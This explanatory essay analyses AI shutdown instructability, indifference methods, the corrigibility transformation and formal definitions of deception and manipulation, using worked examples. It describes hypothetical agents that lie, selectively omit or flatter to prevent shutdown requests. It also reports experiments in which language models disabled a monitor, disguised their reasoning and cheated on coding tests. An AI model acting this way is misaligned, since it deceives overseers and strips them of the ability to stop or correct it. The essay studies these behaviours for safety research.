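Both indifference methods fail in Carey and Everitt's appendix example of an agent that manipulates a human and then obeys them. The human is equally likely to want the agent to continue (l = 1) or to stop (l = 0), and the agent can manipulate them (d1 = 1) or leave them alone (d1 = 0). As usual, s = 1 means that the agent continues. The figure gives the agent the reward

R = hR1 + β(1 − h)R0, with R1 = γd1 + s and R0 = −s,

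where β and γ are positive. After a request to continue (h = 1), the agent gains 1 by continuing. After a request to stop (h = 0), it loses β by continuing. The term γd1 is a bonus for the act of manipulation itself, like the extra minute that the chatbot gains from flattery.

The figure's remaining rules are H = l ∧ (d1 ∨ ε) and U = s(3l − 4), where ε is the result of a fair coin toss, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". They don't match the accompanying text. In the text, manipulation makes people fail to ask for shutdown when they want it, but under the printed rule a manipulated human always asks for what they want. The printed U also makes continuing worth −1 to a human who wants it. The following rules fit the text and reproduce the human utilities it reports:

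- Without manipulation, H = l. With manipulation, H = ε, so the request is random.
- U = s(7l − 4). Continuing is worth 3 to a human who wants it and −4 to one who doesn't.

If the agent manipulates the human and then obeys, four cases are equally likely:

| What the human wants | Coin | Request | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (l = 0) | ε = 0 | Stop | 0 |
| Stop (l = 0) | ε = 1 | Continue | −4 |
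| Continue (l = 1) | ε = 0 | Stop | 0 |
| Continue (l = 1) | ε = 1 | Continue | 3 |

The human's average is (0 − 4 + 0 + 3)/4 = −1/4, and the human fails to be vigilant in the second row. If the agent left the human alone and obeyed, the human would get 0 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 3/2.

Under utility indifference, the agent maximises E[R1 | H=1]. This is 1 + γ if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't, so it manipulates. Under causal indifference, it maximises E[R1 | do(H=1)] + βE[R0 | do(H=0)]. An obedient agent gets 0 from the second term, so it again chooses between 1 + γ and 1, and manipulates. (Carey and Everitt's text adds β to the larger score, which doesn't change the choice.) With γ = 0.001, the agent gains 0.001 by manipulating, and the human loses 7/4 on average.

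Indifference still helps here. An agent that maximised R1 would manipulate the human and never stop, for an average of (3 − 4)/2 = −1/2. An indifferent agent halves that loss by obeying, even though half of the requests it obeys are wrong. The example also requires γ to be positive. If manipulation carried a small penalty instead, an agent using either method would not manipulate the human, so how often the methods fail depends on how often an agent's ordinary work rewards behaviour that misleads people.

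### What Propositions 16 and 17 assume

Carey and Everitt do prove positive results about both methods. Proposition 16 states that, for some penalty k, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy if four conditions hold:

1. Every policy whose first decision maximises E[R^N | H=1] ensures vigilance.
2. After any such first decision, the agent can still obey.
3. Under every policy, the overseer might ask for shutdown and might not.
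4. Every policy is cautious.

Proposition 17 does the same for causal indifference and establishes a stronger conclusion, full shutdown instructability. It assumes that for every large enough k, the optimal policy ensures vigilance and is cautious, and that at least one obedient policy exists. This last assumption requires only that some choice at D1 leaves the agent able to obey, which is much weaker than Proposition 16's requirement that the agent can obey after whatever the task led it to do.

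Carey and Everitt call the first condition a bridging assumption. Both propositions assume vigilance and prove only that a large penalty makes the agent obey. For causal indifference, the proof requires a penalty k greater than 2η/P(S≠0 | do(H=0)) for every disobedient policy, where η is the size of the best normal reward available. If the best reward is 10 and some policy disobeys one request in a thousand, k must exceed 20,000. This part of the argument is sound, and it usefully shows that a fixed penalty can secure obedience without any knowledge of U.

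Whether the bridging assumption holds depends on the human as much as on the agent. It is plausible when the human is attentive and can directly see what the agent is doing, and the agent's work doesn't interfere with that view. It is false for the robot's overseer, who can't see the brakes, for the human in Example 25, and for the user who falls asleep during a harmful conversation.

### Should an agent ever prompt a request?

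Some researchers would regard an agent's refusal to spend resources on a warning as correct behaviour. Thorstad quotes three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, it does not try to cause or prevent a press (Thornley's ban), and it otherwise pursues goals competently. The essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* expresses the ban in terms of resources: an agent should turn down any opportunity to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. For the delivery robot, the message about the brakes is such an opportunity.

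Ensuring vigilance can require the robot to influence the overseer. If the overseer won't ask it to stop without a warning, the robot must warn them in order to get a request. It could meet both requirements by stopping on its own, since vigilance requires a request only if a harmful run continues. But then it would have to judge for itself what is bad for the overseer, who would learn nothing about the brakes. The robot could instead report every fault routinely, without aiming to get the button pressed. Whether that counts as trying to cause a press depends on the robot's intent, which also needs to be defined.

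The ban on causing requests guards against agents that value shutdown too highly. Goldstein, who favours building agents whose goal is shutdown, acknowledges that such agents would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting them down, but argues that the problem is not so serious.

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests and also narrows the ban on preventing them to specified circumstances. In the version that matters for his argument, the ban applies only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. This suits a paper about whether off switches answer worries about extinction. It would be far too weak as a general standard for overseers, because a chatbot could comply with it and still talk people out of ending conversations that harm them. Thorstad explicitly leaves deception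 outside the paper's scope.

The revised conditions allow the robot to warn its overseer but don't require it to. A robot that keeps quiet to save a few seconds isn't trying to prevent a request, so it satisfies both Thornley's conditions and Thorstad's.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley also proved that it is hard to make an agent neutral about the button. In Thorstad's account of the theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

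The numerical example of the deceptive agent fits this pattern, but the theorem doesn't need utilities or probabilities like those. It relies on six assumptions about preferences:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of something it likes better.
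- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Thorstad notes that philosophers have challenged several of these principles, and that some natural responses to Thornley reject the last one. An agent averse to interference might leave the button alone even though it would rather keep running. Thorstad also distinguishes preferences that depend on a request from those that don't, giving the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. This distinction explains obedience well, but such a dog may still have a reason to eat behind the sofa, where nobody will see it and ask it to stop.

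If the assumptions hold, a neutral agent cannot have a preference between running and being shut down. Simple indifference isn't enough, because the agent must also care how well its task goes. An agent that is indifferent between shutdown and a good result, and between shutdown and a poor result, must also be indifferent between the two results, so it won't do useful work. Utility indifference avoids this problem by recalculating the compensation for each course of action. The alternative is an agent that has no preference without being indifferent. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm offers a slightly higher salary, although they would take the higher salary at the same firm.

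Thornley's later proposal builds on missing preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes it as a decision procedure that compares only histories (sequences of the agent's actions and what follows from them) of the same length. Delaying shutdown makes a history longer, so an agent with this procedure doesn't give up anything it values to delay it. Hudson objects that the procedure can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

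The rule covers how the agent ranks histories, not whether the overseer knows enough to press the button at the right time. If the delivery robot followed it, a warning would lead to an earlier shutdown and so to a shorter history, which the robot wouldn't compare with a longer one. Among histories of equal length, the one with the warning is worse by 0.001, so the robot would again give no warning.

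### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's own proposal turns nearly any goal into one that accepts "updates", meaning changes of goal or shutdown requests that arrive through designated channels. It has three steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that each action a comes in two versions, a₀ (refuse) and a₁ (accept).
2. Estimate Q(s, a₀), the total future reward that the original goal would give for taking the action in situation s and refusing updates.
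3. Reward the agent with Q(s, a₀) for either version of the action, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.

The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects an action, and it optimizes only for the reward for the current choice. So it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

Hudson illustrates the method with an agent on a grid that must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables it. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, and the tile triggers a request half the time:

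| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the tile, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

If the designers banned refusals, the agent would compare 5 with 9 and head for the button. Being able to refuse without penalty makes that detour pointless, and the new reward then removes the advantage of refusing, so the agent goes straight to the target and stops if asked.

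Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent would choose the same actions if its goal were certain to survive every update. Until the first update signal, the agent also performs as well as it would with the original goal, provided that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The proof covers "basic" goals, under which having a particular goal has no value in itself.

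Hudson tested the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, three models did so in 73.4% of cases on average. The transformed goal reduced this to 1.0%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still cheated 92.2% of the time, which is consistent with the method's aim of stopping them from evading oversight without otherwise improving their behavior. The monitor caught almost all of the cheating in every condition, even when models tried to disguise it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help an overseer who could be fooled. It also didn't test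 whether models would volunteer information that the monitor lacked.

Some weaknesses of indifference remain. Hudson notes that the transformed goal doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking an update if it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends making disruption of the channels at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of its other actions.

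Carey and Everitt require the overseer to be well enough informed, and Hudson writes that the original goal can address this. That is difficult because the transformation values each action as if the agent will refuse updates. In the standard version, Hudson assumes that refusing is the best choice under the original goal. A warning about worn brakes is then worth nothing if its only benefit is that the overseer would stop the robot, because the calculation assumes the robot won't stop. Hudson offers a variant for original goals that sometimes favour accepting updates, where a warning could keep its value. Otherwise, the designer has to reward informing the overseer for its own sake and specify what the overseer ought to know.

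The transformation exists because designers make mistakes when they specify goals, and those mistakes can also affect the part of the goal about informing people. A robot whose goal omits worn brakes from the list of reportable faults will accept every shutdown request it receives, but its overseer may not know to make one.

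## Can manipulation be defined by what the agent intends or leads people to believe?

Corrigibility forbids attempts to manipulate, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that formalising this ban directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Conditions on behaviour are easier to test, and they also apply to agents that don't maximise anything.

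The drawback is that these conditions don't distinguish an agent that deceives its overseer on purpose from one that misleads them by accident. The two may behave differently later. If engineers block one lie, an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to look for another, while one that misled its overseer by accident has no such reason.

### Three ways to miss a request

A delivery robot goes out each morning unless its overseer asks it to shut down. Its brakes are worn on half of the mornings, and it has a sensor that detects this. For the overseer, a trip is worth −5 with worn brakes and +1 with sound ones, and shutdown is worth 0. The robot gets 10 for going out and 2 for shutting down. The overseer asks for shutdown if they learn that the brakes are worn, and otherwise lets the robot go. There are several ways they might fail to learn it:

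- The lie: the robot announces every morning that its brakes are sound.
- The inspection report: the robot truthfully announces every morning that its brakes passed an inspection in March, and leaves out today's sensor reading.
- The wheel wash: the robot washes its wheels every morning to prevent rust, which is worth 1 to it. The water also rinses off the dust that would have shown the overseer that the brakes were worn. The robot doesn't know that the overseer looks at the dust.

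In each case, the overseer sees the same thing whether the brakes are worn or sound. Given their evidence, a trip's expected value is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, so they should ask for shutdown. They don't, so they are not vigilant. As with the hidden gas warning, the result depends on the odds. If the brakes were worn on only one morning in ten, the expected value would be 0.4, and the overseer would be vigilant in all three cases.

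### Intention as a reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition and illustrate it with simple examples. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

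In symbols, let R be the reward the agent pursues, π its policy, and ρ another policy it could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E^π[R] ≤ E^ρ[R, with Y held at the values it has under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if that policy also produced Y. If the alternative is then at least as good, Y was the agent's reason for not choosing it. The requirement that no smaller set will do excludes by-products such as Alice's car.

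The robot gets 10 every morning by lying. If it reported its brakes honestly, it would get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average. If the overseer were certain not to request shutdown even on mornings with worn brakes, the robot would also get 10 by being honest. So the robot intends the overseer not to request shutdown on those mornings. The same calculation applies to the inspection report.

When the robot washes its wheels, by contrast, it intends only to prevent rust. In its model of the world, washing has no effect on the overseer, and if the wheels were certain to stay free of rust, not washing them would be just as good. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent can never intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence.

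Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition allows an agent to intend an outcome it can't influence. It requires the agent to regard an intended outcome as the best of all possible outcomes, including those it can't bring about. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a recommendation system that gets its highest reward when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the original definition, the system intends the user to keep watching only in that case, which is the one case it can't influence. The refined definition applies to each situation separately, so a robot doesn't intend an overseer's silence if the overseer was asleep anyway.

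Both versions depend on which alternatives one compares the agent's policy with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. The robot's overseer lets it go unless they learn of a fault, so the robot would also get 10 by saying nothing. If silence is the only alternative, neither the lie nor the inspection report gains the robot anything, so it doesn't intend the absence of a request.

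Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives may have to include what society regards as the moral choice. For the robot, this would presumably be a full report on its brakes. The definition of intent would then need a standard for what an overseer should be told, and the definition of vigilance lacks that standard too.

### When is a side effect unintended?

If the robot learns that its overseer looks at the dust, the wheel wash no longer counts as an accident. On a morning with worn brakes, the robot expects 11 from washing its wheels and 2 from leaving them dirty. Leaving them dirty would be worth 3 if the wheels were certain to stay free of rust, 10 if the overseer were certain to let the robot go, and 11 only if both were certain. The robot therefore intends both outcomes.

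This robot would wash its wheels even if the overseer were going to stop it anyway, since 3 is more than 2. But the definition counts an outcome as intended if it is any part of the agent's reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed it this way so that a murderer who plants a bomb to kill two people, and would have planted it to kill either one, counts as intending both deaths.

A causally indifferent robot could know about the dust and still not intend the missing request. It compares its options as if its choice had no effect on the overseer's request, so washing is worth 11 and not washing is worth 10, with the difference due entirely to preventing rust. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path in the causal diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the test for an instrumental control incentive.

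A ban on intended manipulation therefore exempts agents that don't gain from misleading their overseer or don't know they are doing it. Ward and colleagues note that the law also has a concept of indirect intent, which covers side effects almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. This would include the indifferent robot that knows about the dust, but not the robot that has never considered what its overseer looks at. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility of asking whether harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

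Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness can serve this purpose because it doesn't require intent. It takes the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative action, and reduces it if the alternative would have been costly. Washing raises the probability of a trip with worn brakes from 0 to 0.5, and not washing has a cost of 1 for the robot. If N, which sets how much costs matter, is 10, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.45. The measure can also be calculated with the probabilities the agent should have had, so that a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings can still be blameworthy. But to apply this to a delivery robot, somebody has to decide what the robot should know about its overseer.

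### A causal definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two colleagues built a definition of deception on this account of intent in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
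2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is defined here by behaviour, so someone believes φ if they act as though they had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if they had observed that φ is false. The robot's overseer counts as believing the brakes are sound because they let the robot go, as they would after seeing sound brakes, and would have stopped it after seeing worn ones. An overseer who never stops the robot, whatever they see, has no belief about the brakes in this sense, so nobody can deceive them about the brakes.

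Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. T can't see which, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S therefore gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would do better to retreat, for a total of 3. It defends in order to prevent the attack, T wrongly takes it to be strong, and S doesn't believe that it is strong. (The paper's text has "weak" for "strong" in this last step.)

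The lie and the inspection report satisfy all three clauses on mornings when the brakes are worn. The definition doesn't require a false statement, so a true but selective statement can count as deception. The wheel wash doesn't satisfy the first clause because the robot doesn't intend to affect the overseer's decision.

The definition also covers the household robot that hid warnings of gas leaks from a vigilant overseer. During a leak, the overseer acts as though there were none, while the robot knows about the leak and hides the warning to keep running. The overseer might know that there is a one-in-ten chance of a leak, but the definition counts acting on a reasonable bet as a belief. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word but gives a sensible result. In the reverse case, the chatbot user who fell asleep stopped being vigilant without being deceived.

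Unlike an indifference method, a ban on deception leaves the agent free to inform people. Sahbane and colleagues test this in a second game, where T must guess which of three values a variable has and S can report it. One time in ten, S would gain more if T guessed wrong. When they removed S's influence on T during training, S learned nothing useful, because influencing T was its only way to get any reward. They then used a "shield", which rejects any candidate policy that meets the definition of deception, and S learned to report the true value every time. The shield has to check every possible situation, which is feasible in a game this small but may not be in a realistic one.

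### Does a deceiver have to know the truth?

The third clause requires only that S does not believe φ. A robot with no brake sensor might announce every morning that its brakes are sound, because its overseer would otherwise inspect them. It would say this whatever the state of its brakes, so it has no belief about them, and it is deceiving its overseer on mornings when they are worn. A robot that relies on a faulty sensor believes what it reports, so it is mistaken but not deceiving its overseer.

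Several papers set a stricter standard. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief the model considers false, and proposes separate mathematical measures for the intention and the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to have an accurate picture of the facts and keep it to itself. The robot without a sensor meets neither requirement, although its overseer is as badly misled as if the robot had known the facts.

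*AI Deception* (2025) formally defines deception without requiring intention: a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. The survey also counts strategic silence as deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent and whether it includes silence. Some object that a definition without intent would include honest mistakes, while others accept that a person can deceive without knowing that the belief they cause is false.

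The table compares the results for the delivery robot on mornings with worn brakes.

| | Lie | Inspection report | Wheel wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the overseer vigilant if brakes are worn half the time? | No | No | No |
| Is the overseer vigilant if brakes are worn one time in ten? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the robot intend the missing request, compared with honest reporting? | Yes | Yes | No |
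| Is it deception under the three clauses? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it deception by effect, as in *AI Deception*? | Yes | Yes | Only if clean wheels count as a signal |

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Carey and Everitt's case for relying on behaviour would be much weaker if an outsider could also test for intent. Ward and colleagues propose testing for it by guaranteeing the outcome the agent is suspected of seeking and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If the robot starts reporting worn brakes once its overseer can no longer stop it, it was lying to avoid being stopped. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent would choose optimally after every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains from the change.

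Language models meet these conditions only roughly. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user thought they were having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance, which is plausible. In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

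*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem. Changing the description of a situation may change what a model believes or prompt it to play a role, and it is difficult to tell which has happened. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates a model's preference for a false answer from its sensitivity to whether misleading someone would be advantageous. In guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of open-weight models, some behaviour looked deceptive but did not come from the proposed mechanism. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for deceiving them. Tests for intent can therefore detect real effects, but they require control over what the model takes to be true, which an ordinary overseer rarely has.

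### Is manipulation simpler to define than deception?

Stuart Armstrong, an early proponent of utility indifference, has argued that manipulation may be easier to define than deception. Manipulation aims at a preferred outcome, so a designer can rule out at least some kinds of it by specifying outcomes that the agent must not aim for. Deception concerns what a person ends up believing, and defining it requires a model of that person. Telling the truth isn't always enough to avoid deception, because people misinterpret what they hear, and a lie can sometimes make their beliefs more accurate.

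For example, an overseer might halve every wear figure the robot reports. If the robot reports 80% when the true figure is 40%, the overseer correctly believes it is 40%. The three-clause definition doesn't count this as deception, because the overseer has no false belief about the wear. But applying the definition requires knowing how the overseer interprets the robot's figures.

Armstrong also considers judging truthfulness by behaviour. One AI system would tell a person something, and a second would try to recover the original information from how the person then behaves. But this rewards the systems for making the person's behaviour easy to decode, whatever the person believes, and might even encourage them to replace the person. Armstrong concludes that deception should probably be treated separately from corrigibility.

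The delivery robot example partly supports this. A ban on aiming to prevent a shutdown request covers the lie and the inspection report without referring to what the overseer believes. Neither the ban nor the definition of deception covers the wheel wash. Armstrong's ban is simpler because it is, in effect, only the first clause of that definition.

The ban also covers more than deception. When an overseer is about to cancel a trip even though the brakes are sound, the robot might show them an accurate sensor reading so that they let the trip go ahead. The ban forbids this because the robot intends to change the overseer's decision, even though the overseer ends up with a true belief and makes a better decision. The other two clauses exclude this case from deception. Intentional influence is therefore simple to define, but manipulation in the ordinary sense is only a part of it.

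### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for what else might separate manipulation from other influence. They identify four components in earlier definitions and find difficulties with each of them:

- An incentive exists if changing people's behaviour or beliefs would increase the reward the system receives in training. A system may fail to act on an incentive, and one with random settings could in principle manipulate someone without any.
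- Intent means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, but without it, a system that stumbles on a harmful trick while exploring at random would count as manipulative.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It isn't clear what they have to be unaware of, since few people understand how any AI system works.
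- Harm depends on a judgement about which changes in a person are bad for them, so it is value-laden.

The delivery robot has an incentive in all three cases, because it gains when its overseer doesn't stop it. The influence is covert each time, and a trip with worn brakes harms the overseer. Only intent distinguishes the wheel wash from the others. Carroll and colleagues mention a weaker requirement from the philosopher Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A robot that never checks how its actions affect its overseer might be reckless in this sense.

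Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't have to create false beliefs. They think manipulation probably does have to be covert. If people know about the influence and accept it, it is persuasion, and if they know but don't accept it, it is coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative even though they can be open. A robot could tell its overseer, accurately, that a sick neighbour will miss a meal if the robot stays in, and repeat this until the overseer gives way. The overseer knows what the robot is doing and has no false belief about the brakes. A definition based on deception or covertness would miss this case, even though the robot intends to prevent a request. If the overseer's evidence indicates that the trip is bad for them, they also fail to be vigilant.

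### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Current evaluations often define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion instead gives people facts and sound reasons they can examine. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as influence that often works covertly or exploits vulnerabilities to bypass deliberate scrutiny.

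Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. The process is always harmful, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves, but the outcome doesn't always leave them worse off. On this account, the robot's lie is wrong even if worn brakes are so rare that the overseer counts as vigilant. The inspection report is a less clear case, because the overseer reasons well from what they hear and the fault is in what the robot leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information as a method of manipulation, but whether an omission misrepresents the brakes depends on what the overseer could reasonably expect a report to contain. The wheel wash falls outside their definition because it isn't deliberate.

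In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) objects that defining manipulation as bypassing reason is too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because people accept much of what others tell them without deliberating, and this isn't generally considered manipulation. It is too narrow because charm and peer pressure can be manipulative even when they leave a person's reasoning intact. Klenk instead proposes that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. This "indifference" to people's reasons is unrelated to indifference methods. Klenk's definition doesn't require a mind with intentions, because one can ask what function a method of influence serves.

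Klenk's criterion covers the lie, the inspection report and the guilt trip. It excludes the wheel wash, which isn't meant to influence anyone. It would cover a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking, even if the chatbot isn't designed to affect whether they ask it to stop, because the flattery is meant to influence them by something other than reasons. A test based only on whether the agent intended to prevent a request to stop would exclude both the wheel wash and the chatbot, since the missing request is a side effect in each case.

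The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The disagreement also affects honest warnings. Suppose a robot with worn brakes shows its overseer today's sensor reading and a photograph of a real crash. The photograph adds no information about the brakes and works by frightening the overseer, but it may be what gets them to make the right request. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues discuss graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which give people no new information but are not clearly manipulative.

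## Why is it hard to say which influence on an overseer is manipulation?

One could define manipulation only by its effects, whatever the agent intends or the overseer believes. An agent would then manipulate its overseer if it changed what they would otherwise have asked for. It is hard to say what they would otherwise have asked for, because whatever the agent says or leaves out affects them. One therefore has to choose a situation to compare with, known as a baseline.

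Suppose an agent does a firm's purchasing, and its overseer decides every quarter whether to shut it down. This quarter the agent saved money, lost a reliable supplier and made a payment that nobody can explain. If the agent tells the overseer nothing, there is a 30% chance they will ask for shutdown. If it tells them everything, the chance is 60%. The agent could also write one of two true summaries, either a candid one that covers the supplier and the payment or a flattering one that emphasizes the savings.

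| | Probability of a shutdown request | Distance from silence | Distance from full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid summary | 55% | 25 points | 5 points |
| Flattering summary | 25% | 5 points | 35 points |

The candid summary distorts the request five times as much as the flattering one when the baseline is silence, but the flattering summary distorts it seven times as much when the baseline is full disclosure. A designer who penalised departures from silence would therefore get an agent that prefers the flattering summary to the candid one, and prefers saying nothing to giving either.

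These distances also don't show which requests change. An overseer might request shutdown in 30% of quarters, all of them bad, and then, after misleading summaries, request it in a different 30%, all of them good. The probability of a request is the same, but every request is now wrong. Comparing requests case by case would reveal this, but it would still require a baseline. The definition of vigilance avoids needing one only because it takes the overseer's evidence as given.

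### Full disclosure is not neutral either

Full disclosure favours the candid summary, which makes it seem the better baseline, but people have limited time and attention. If the purchasing agent hands over a complete 400-page log and the overseer can read only 40 pages, the result may depend on whether the strange payment is on page 12 or page 312.

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't get through them all, so the valet can skew the will by putting a few good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better for the valet to pick a representative selection, and better still to ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and pick photos relevant to that.

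The example gets harder if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him, or choose photos that bear on flattery anyway? Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have done in his prime, but have a false picture of what he was like then. Which photos are "representative" depends on whether they are meant to reflect his present self, his past self or his idea of his past self.

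So the 60% in the purchasing example has to be the probability that an imagined overseer would ask for shutdown after understanding everything relevant and giving it the right weight, not the probability that the real overseer would ask for it after receiving all the documents. Nobody can observe the imagined overseer, and deciding what is relevant already requires some view of what the real overseer cares about.

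### A formal measure of manipulation

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a measure that uses inaction as its baseline but doesn't treat all influence alike. It combines how much power a person has with how much their values have changed.

Power, for Harms, means that the world responds to what a person does in a way that suits their values. Let v be the person's values, written as a function that gives each outcome d a number. The measure compares acting on v with acting on some other values, v′, chosen at random:

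power = E[v(d), if the person acts on v] − E[v(d), if the person acts on v′].

Harms sets the person's underlying values to v′ in both terms, so v can affect the outcome only through the person's action. The random values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. If the distribution instead reflected the values people are likely to have, an agent could raise the score by making people's values more random.

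Harms illustrates this with a queen who orders dinner. She rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.645, and her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she had ordered according to random tastes, every dish would have been equally likely, and her dinner would have been worth 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference between these two averages, about 31. If her servants never made mistakes, it would be about 57.

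If the servants instead read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders, her power is zero because her orders don't affect what she gets.

Harms then compares the agent's policy π with a null policy π₀, under which the agent does nothing. Empowerment is the increase in expected power from π₀ to π, and

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim − 1.

Here sim measures how similar the person's likely values are under π and π₀. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. One of Harms's suggestions is sim = e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An agent scores 0 if it neither reduces the person's power nor changes their values.

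The measure works well for lies. Suppose the queen's servants are perfect, but an agent swaps the labels for pizza and broccoli on the menu. Averaged over all the tastes she might have, her power falls from about 43 to 0. Her values haven't changed, so sim is 1 and the agent's manipulation score is about 43. The candid purchasing summary should score 0, because it helps the overseer match their request to what they want. So the measure doesn't penalise an agent for giving people information that leaves their values unchanged, even though Harms's baseline is silence.

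### When honest information changes what people value

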